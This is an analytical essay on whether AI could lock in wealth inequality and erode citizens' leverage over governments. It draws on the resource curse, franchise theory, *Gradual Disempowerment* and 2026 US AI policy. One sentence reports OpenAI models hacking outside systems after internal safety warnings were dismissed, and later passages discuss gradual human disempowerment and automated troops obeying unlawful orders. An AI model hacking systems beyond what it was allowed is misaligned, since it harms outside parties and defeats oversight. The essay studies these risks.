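In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), the blogger L Rudolf L argues that AI could preserve today's ranking of people by wealth. The argument assumes that AI does nearly all the work people are now paid for.

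Rich people today have trouble hiring talent. They often can't recognise it, it is scarce, and the most talented people tend to care about something other than pay. AI removes these obstacles, because anyone who can afford the computing power can run copies of the best AI researcher and have them work on whatever the buyer wants. Rich people can then buy results more reliably, while people without money lose the advantage that talent gave some of them.

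L Rudolf L argues that AI could close several of the usual routes to the top. Investors could fund hundreds of AI-run start-ups instead of backing human founders. AI would overtake people in science, and the volume of machine-made ideas would leave human thinkers with little influence. Politics might change least, because people probably want human politicians. Redistribution seems unlikely on this account because, as the historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler*, large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse or plague.

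The best outcome L Rudolf L's essay describes is a society like Norway, but richer, more unequal and almost unchanging, where everyone lives well from the machines' output. In a worse one, people's rank depends permanently on what their families owned when AI replaced labour. The essay's main concern is this loss of social mobility, along with the weaker incentive for institutions to care about people. Many readers mistook it for advice to save money.

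Several commenters on the forum LessWrong question whether today's owners would keep their position. One points out that Roman emperors, medieval lords and the industrialists of the late nineteenth century also believed their power was permanent. Another notes that rich companies often lose to newcomers, citing Google, which invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models) but had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because those newcomers won partly by attracting talented people, and L Rudolf L is describing a time when that no longer helps.

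A stronger objection is that "capital" covers very different assets. One reply contrasts cash, which could lose its value, with a nuclear power station that supplies AI data centres. According to another, value will move to whatever limits production next, so wealth would depend on owning that. In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, Milanovic similarly expects AI to ruin some capitalists by making their investments obsolete. If a family's 10 million dollars in assets grew by 2 per cent a year, and an early AI company employee's 1 million grew by 10 per cent, the employee would be richer after about 31 years.

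Trammell and Patel also expect the wealth ranking to keep changing for a long time, because they think the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors will end up owning nearly everything. Wealth would then be extremely unequal, but many of today's rich families would no longer be among the richest.

Owners also need someone to enforce their rights. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a LessWrong post, notes that revolutionaries took the French nobles' property by force, and warns that complicated laws and financial rules could dispossess today's owners without violence. Automation could also hurt owners of capital by shrinking the middle class that buys mass-produced goods, a possibility Saint-Paul (2025) examines in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*.

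L Rudolf L and Milanović and Gilman agree that skills could lose most of their value. What remains in dispute is whether people now at the top would stay there, and some of the evidence will appear well before full automation:

| What to measure | Today's elites are losing their place | Today's elites are keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of experienced lawyers, doctors and programmers | Falls for years relative to average pay | Holds up while fewer beginners get in |
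| People in the top tenth for both pay and capital | Become rarer, as in Mexico | Become more common, and are mostly members' children |
| New companies | Keep overtaking richer ones | Seldom do, because money buys the same AI talent for everyone |
| The richest families | Change as old investments lose value | Stay the same for decades |

New companies are still overtaking old ones in 2026. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, is aiming for a valuation above 2 trillion dollars. This is consistent with L Rudolf L's argument, in which the ranking becomes fixed only once AI has replaced most labour. Until then, AI may create new fortunes faster than it helps protect existing ones.

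### Are AI companies becoming a new elite?

Milanović and Gilman put the few thousand people who own the AI models at the top of the future society they describe. Anthropic's accounts show how quickly such a group could rise and how much it depends on others. The company's revenue was 17 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026). It still made an operating loss of 567 million dollars, and it has committed to spend about 895 billion dollars, or 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, mostly on computing.

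Commitments of this size give a company influence over suppliers and over towns that want data centres, but also make it dependent on investors and chip sellers. Nvidia made a net profit of 65.3 billion dollars in its latest quarter, according to *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026). For now, far more of the profit goes to Nvidia, which makes a scarce input, than to Anthropic. Leigh warns that a handful of model owners could become like toll roads that the whole economy has to use. But they could charge high prices only if customers had no good alternative, and downloadable models are only some months behind theirs.

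Governments remain much larger than AI companies. The American federal government collects about 5 trillion dollars a year, more than 70 times Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, and it can tax, prosecute or take over a company. So far it has mostly asked for cooperation. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models before release (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). An executive order of June 2026 directed the Treasury and two security agencies to work with companies on a voluntary basis to find and fix software weaknesses (CGTN, 2026).

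The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI, which federal agencies must now use under an order signed the same day (The White House's *Fact Sheet*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it fits on one page and asks for four layers of checks, including outside evaluations and independent board-level supervision. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord also mentions possible future laws.

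The accord set no dates, so the White House announced some on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

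The companies let officials see unreleased models, and in return they keep most decisions for themselves and gain the government's public approval. This ties them to the state, but the state has not absorbed them. Absorption would mean that officials approved releases, directed the computing power or owned a controlling share, as Burnham expected of industry in general.

### Who could hold them to account?

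The accord's auditors will have a conflict of interest, because each company hires its own. Accountants who audit public companies have the same conflict, but they work under legal standards and can lose their licence for a false report, while the accord's auditors are backed only by a voluntary pact. Outside checks are needed because internal warnings may not be enough. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

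The government can demand more than the accord requires. In October, its AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Without a law, however, such demands depend on what the president wants at the time. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a cabinet fiercely divided over AI. A company may therefore gain more by winning over the right official than by meeting a published standard.

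Secrecy makes the problem worse. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates objected that the government was reviewing the most advanced AI under a confidential framework and asked the president to publish it. There are good reasons to hide details that would help hackers, but they don't justify hiding the rules themselves, because outsiders then can't tell whether officials are checking the companies or favouring them.

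Selling shares to the public makes a company somewhat more open, because it must publish its accounts and describe its risks. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI has delayed its listing. But shareholders mainly want profit, and founders can keep control by giving themselves extra votes.

A legislature could go further and make audits compulsory, publish their results and let courts punish false reports. The House of Lords gave up its veto in 1911 after the government had won two elections on the issue. AI companies have no formal veto, but a government that relied on them for defence and revenue might hesitate to confront them, especially if it had come to depend less on its citizens.

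## Would governments still need their citizens?

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers, officials and workers, which gives people leverage. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to pay for schools, and one that relies on railway workers has a reason to listen when they threaten to strike. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders, and a ruler loses power if enough of them do.

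An automated economy could remove each kind of leverage. Companies that own machines would pay most of the taxes, drones could replace many soldiers, and software could do much of the work of a tax office or a benefits agency. Strikes would do little damage if machines did the work. The argument depends on the claim that people won their rights largely because rulers needed or feared them, which scholars dispute.

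### Why elites extended the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote to prevent revolution. Promising to spend more on the poor was less credible, because elites could stop once the threat had passed. Extending the vote made redistribution more likely to last, because voters help choose the government that sets future taxes.

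Suppose workers earn 20 a year and would earn 30 after a successful revolt, but can threaten one only about one year in ten. If the elite doubles their income to 40 in those years and pays nothing extra in the others, workers average 22, so they would do better to revolt when they can. Voting rights that raised their income to 31 every year would satisfy them. If workers could threaten a revolt every year, the elite could pay them 31 without giving them the vote, because they could revolt if it missed a payment.

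If AI-equipped police could stop any revolt, the elite in this example would not need to offer money or the vote. The theory is less clear about people who can already vote, because Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that nobody can take the vote away.

Britain's electoral reform of 1832 fits the theory well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced it, said he wanted to prevent the need for a revolution. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places close to the Swing riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831. Later extensions of voting rights fit less well. New Zealand, for example, gave women the vote in 1893 without any threat of revolution.

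In a rival account, the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states conceded rights because they needed people's money and military service for war. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men, and let men who had served in the war vote from the age of 19. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) offer another explanation, which doesn't depend on any threat. In their model, much of the elite wants a wider vote because politicians with a large electorate spend less on favours for a few supporters and more on things like clean water.

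If governments granted rights because they feared revolt or needed soldiers, automation could weaken the reason to uphold those rights. If rights came from competition within the elite, they could survive as long as parties compete. The vote may also do less to reduce inequality than the theory of revolt suggests. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues) finds that democracy does not uniformly reduce inequality after taxes.

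### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system trying to seize power. People influence all three deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also influence them just by taking part, because an economy, an army or a religion that ruins the people it depends on eventually fails. The paper suggests that this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

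Governments have several reasons to automate their own work. AI may be cheaper than officials, rival states may be using it, and it does not build a personal following or take bribes. It could also draft and interpret laws. If those laws became too complex for people to understand without AI, citizens would find it harder to use the courts against the state.

Losses in one area could cause losses in another. A company that replaces its staff with AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying against restrictions and on advertising that makes automation popular. Weaker restrictions then allow more automation. Even a remedy such as taxing AI companies and supporting everyone else can backfire, because it makes people dependent on the government just as the government becomes less dependent on them.

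Culture could make resistance harder. Ideas that severely harmed their followers have tended to die out with them, but AI systems could go on spreading such ideas. AI companions and personalised news could also give whoever controls them influence over what people want.

These mechanisms are plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how strong they are or how quickly they would work. The same links can protect people, since voters who still influence the government can press it to limit lobbying. Jedlička's criticism that such scenarios leave out resistance applies here too. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that resistance could weaken as people lose income, useful work and reliable information together. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

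### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies have two incentives to look after ordinary people, who bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power. Once AI does the work, both incentives may disappear. For example, a government that earned nothing from educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

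Bronze was once so scarce that it could equip only a small elite of warriors in chariots. Cheaper iron later armed large numbers of foot soldiers, and power became less concentrated. AI weapons could concentrate power again if a few people controlled them.

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer growth and worse government than their wealth would suggest. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. This measure is useful, but Norway is one of the world's strongest democracies, so a government's sources of revenue do not determine how it treats people.

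Drago and Laine expect the curse to take hold unless people deliberately prevent it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a similar outcome, in which AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk (unlikely but extreme).

### Does oil make countries less democratic?

A rentier state lives on income from a resource such as oil, and so depends little on taxing its citizens' work. Such states are the closest existing comparison to a government funded by machines. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a score from 0 for the least democratic to 10 for the most. In simplified form, the calculation is

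score = a + b·oil + c·minerals + d·(score five years earlier) + other influences

Here oil and minerals are a country's exports of each as a percentage of its output, measured five years earlier. The other influences include income per person, the Muslim share of the population and events that affected all countries in a given year. Ross estimated b at about −0.035. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria, where oil exports were about 45 per cent of output, would score roughly 1.5 points lower than a similar country with no oil exports.

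Crop exports had no such effect. That fits the rentier theory, because farming employs many people and gives the government little direct income. The harm was greater in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, new oil exports worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 if income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

Part of oil's effect on democracy seems to come through taxes. Countries that relied more on taxes on goods, income and profits became more democratic, and controlling for this reliance reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. But Ross counted company taxes together with taxes on people, so this result cannot show whether democracy would weaken if governments taxed AI companies instead of workers. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, which could help them suppress opposition.

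Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argue that comparisons between countries are misleading. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences may explain both its government and its reliance on oil. They therefore used data from 1800 to 2006 to compare each country with its own past, which removes the influence of anything about a country that stays constant. They found no resource curse. Ross had noted in 2001 that oil's effect lost statistical significance in a similar test.

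Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that both sides were partly right. Oil had no clear effect on democratisation before the 1970s. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of the largest ones. The difference also appears when they compare each country with its own past. They argue that the effect changed because foreign companies took most of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts.

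Researchers still disagree about whether oil income harms democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and civil rights. Ross (2013) reviews the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and considers the evidence robust that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. The claim that oil destroys established democracies matters most for rich countries adopting AI, but it has less support.

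### Norway and Kuwait

Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a free press, when companies found large oil fields there in 1969. The government taxes oil profits at 78 per cent and saves much of the money in a fund worth about $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

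Norway is an imperfect test of whether good institutions are enough, because its government never stopped needing its people. Most government revenue still comes from outside the oil industry, and ordinary Norwegians pay high taxes. Norway's institutions protected it when oil made the government somewhat less dependent on its citizens, but full automation could reduce that dependence much further.

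Before oil, Kuwait's ruling family depended on merchants for money. When the ruler raised taxes in 1910, several leading pearl merchants moved to Bahrain with their boats and crews, and he backed down to bring them back. Oil exports began in 1946 and ended the family's dependence on the merchants. The political scientist Jill Crystal, whom Ross cites, found that oil made the government less accountable to them. They remained rich but could no longer hurt the ruler by leaving.

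Kuwait has had an elected parliament, unusually strong for the Gulf, since 1963, but its emirs suspended it in 1976, 1986 and 2024. Most working citizens have government jobs, and none pay income tax. Kuwaitis lost influence without becoming poor, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect in their milder scenario.

Rentier states treat their people very differently, even when their incomes are similar. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think threats of revolt explain much of Oman's generosity. Oman's sultan fought a rebellion in the south until the mid-1970s.

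People can have leverage over a government that does not need their taxes if they can threaten to revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would work in an automated state, because AI surveillance could detect a revolt early and drones could defeat it. They also point out that a ruler who grants benefits out of fear can withdraw them once the fear passes.

### How AI income differs from oil income

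Norway can tax oil profits at 78 per cent because oil fields cannot move. AI capital is more mobile. A data centre is hard to relocate, but its owner can build the next one elsewhere, send new chips abroad, copy a model in hours and book profits in a country with low taxes. A government that relied on AI companies would therefore have less power over them than Norway has over oil companies. Its position might resemble that of Kuwait's rulers before oil, who depended on pearl merchants who could leave.

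The government would still be answerable to company owners. They want reliable courts and secure property, which can protect other people too, but they have less reason to care about schools or pensions.

Who collects the profits also matters. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil strengthened authoritarian governments only once the money reached the state. Private companies now own most leading AI models, as foreign companies once controlled most oil exports, so the immediate danger may be the companies' influence more than governments' independence from their citizens. This would change if governments took over the companies or taxed them heavily.

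In other ways, AI could weaken people's leverage more than oil has. A ruler with oil money still depends on soldiers who can change sides, but AI could replace some of them. Oil also runs out, which has encouraged countries such as Saudi Arabia to develop other industries that need skilled workers. Governments that rely on AI would have no similar reason to do so.

### Automation and public budgets

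The oil comparison also suggests that automation would make governments rich. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, find that, in the European Union, it could make their budgets tighter at first. They write the government's yearly deficit, before interest payments, as

b = s_E − τ_L·s_L − τ_K(1 − s_L) − τ_c(1 − s_E) − τ

All the amounts are shares of national income. s_E is spending on public services, and s_L is labour's share of income. τ_L, τ_K and τ_c are the tax rates on labour, capital and private consumption, and the last τ covers everything else in the budget. European countries mostly tax labour more heavily than capital. If labour were taxed at 40 per cent and capital at 20 per cent, moving 5 per cent of national income from workers to owners of capital would cost the government 1 per cent of national income.

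In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in private business and 2.5 per cent in public services, and the economy grows by 12 per cent. People want better health care and education as they get richer, and if the government provides them, the deficit rises by nearly 1 per cent of national income. Almost all of that rise comes from lower taxes on capital, with only a tiny part due to Baumol's cost disease in public services.

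If the government instead holds the amount of public services fixed, the deficit falls by 1.5 per cent of national income. It could also let services grow by 7.3 per cent without increasing the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 per cent. Where foreigners own the new machines, the deficit may rise even if services are held fixed, because much of the income leaves the country untaxed.

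European governments would still depend on their voters after early automation on this scale. Tax receipts would grow, but more slowly than the economy, so governments would have to ask for higher taxes or disappoint people who wanted better services. In the model, everyone who wants work finds it, so higher unemployment could make the pressure worse. The model also covers only a small step towards automation, so it offers little guidance on a government's position if almost all income came from capital.

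### What could keep governments accountable?

Governments could shift taxes from labour to capital as automation proceeds. That would deal with the deficit but not with citizens' loss of leverage, because the government would then depend on the owners of capital for revenue. Universal basic capital could help with both problems by making citizens the owners, provided that the government could not easily take back their shares or income.

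Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut it by about half to help close a budget deficit, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that he could. In 2018 voters elected a successor who had promised to restore the dividend, but legislators have mostly continued to pay less than the old formula would give. Voters still had some influence over the payment, but they had no legally enforceable right to it.

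AI could also make resistance easier to organise. It can translate messages, help people without lawyers write legal complaints, and find waste or corruption in a public budget. But it also helps police identify the organisers, and however well organised people are, they can't gain leverage by striking if their work is no longer needed. While some essential tasks still needed people, those who did them could have great leverage. A few hundred power-station engineers, for example, could stop the economy even if millions of other people no longer could, and they might use that power to help everyone or only themselves.

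The strongest reply is that voting rights and courts can outlast the conditions that produced them. Pensioners seldom work, fight or strike, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because so many of them vote. A group can therefore keep its influence without being economically useful, but this doesn't establish that a whole population could, because pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who might resist a government that cancelled elections.

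South Korea's martial law crisis showed how much can depend on soldiers and ordinary citizens. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers hesitated to use force, and citizens helped legislators get inside, where all 190 legislators present voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it within about six hours of declaring it, and the constitutional court removed him from office in April 2025.

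Automated troops might carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers would hesitate to follow. Designers could build them to refuse such orders, and a law could give parliament or the courts a way to disable them, but both safeguards would need testing before a crisis. A country could also deliberately keep people in key military and official posts. Kulveit and colleagues warn that it might then fall behind rivals that did not, so it would be safer for countries to agree to do this together.
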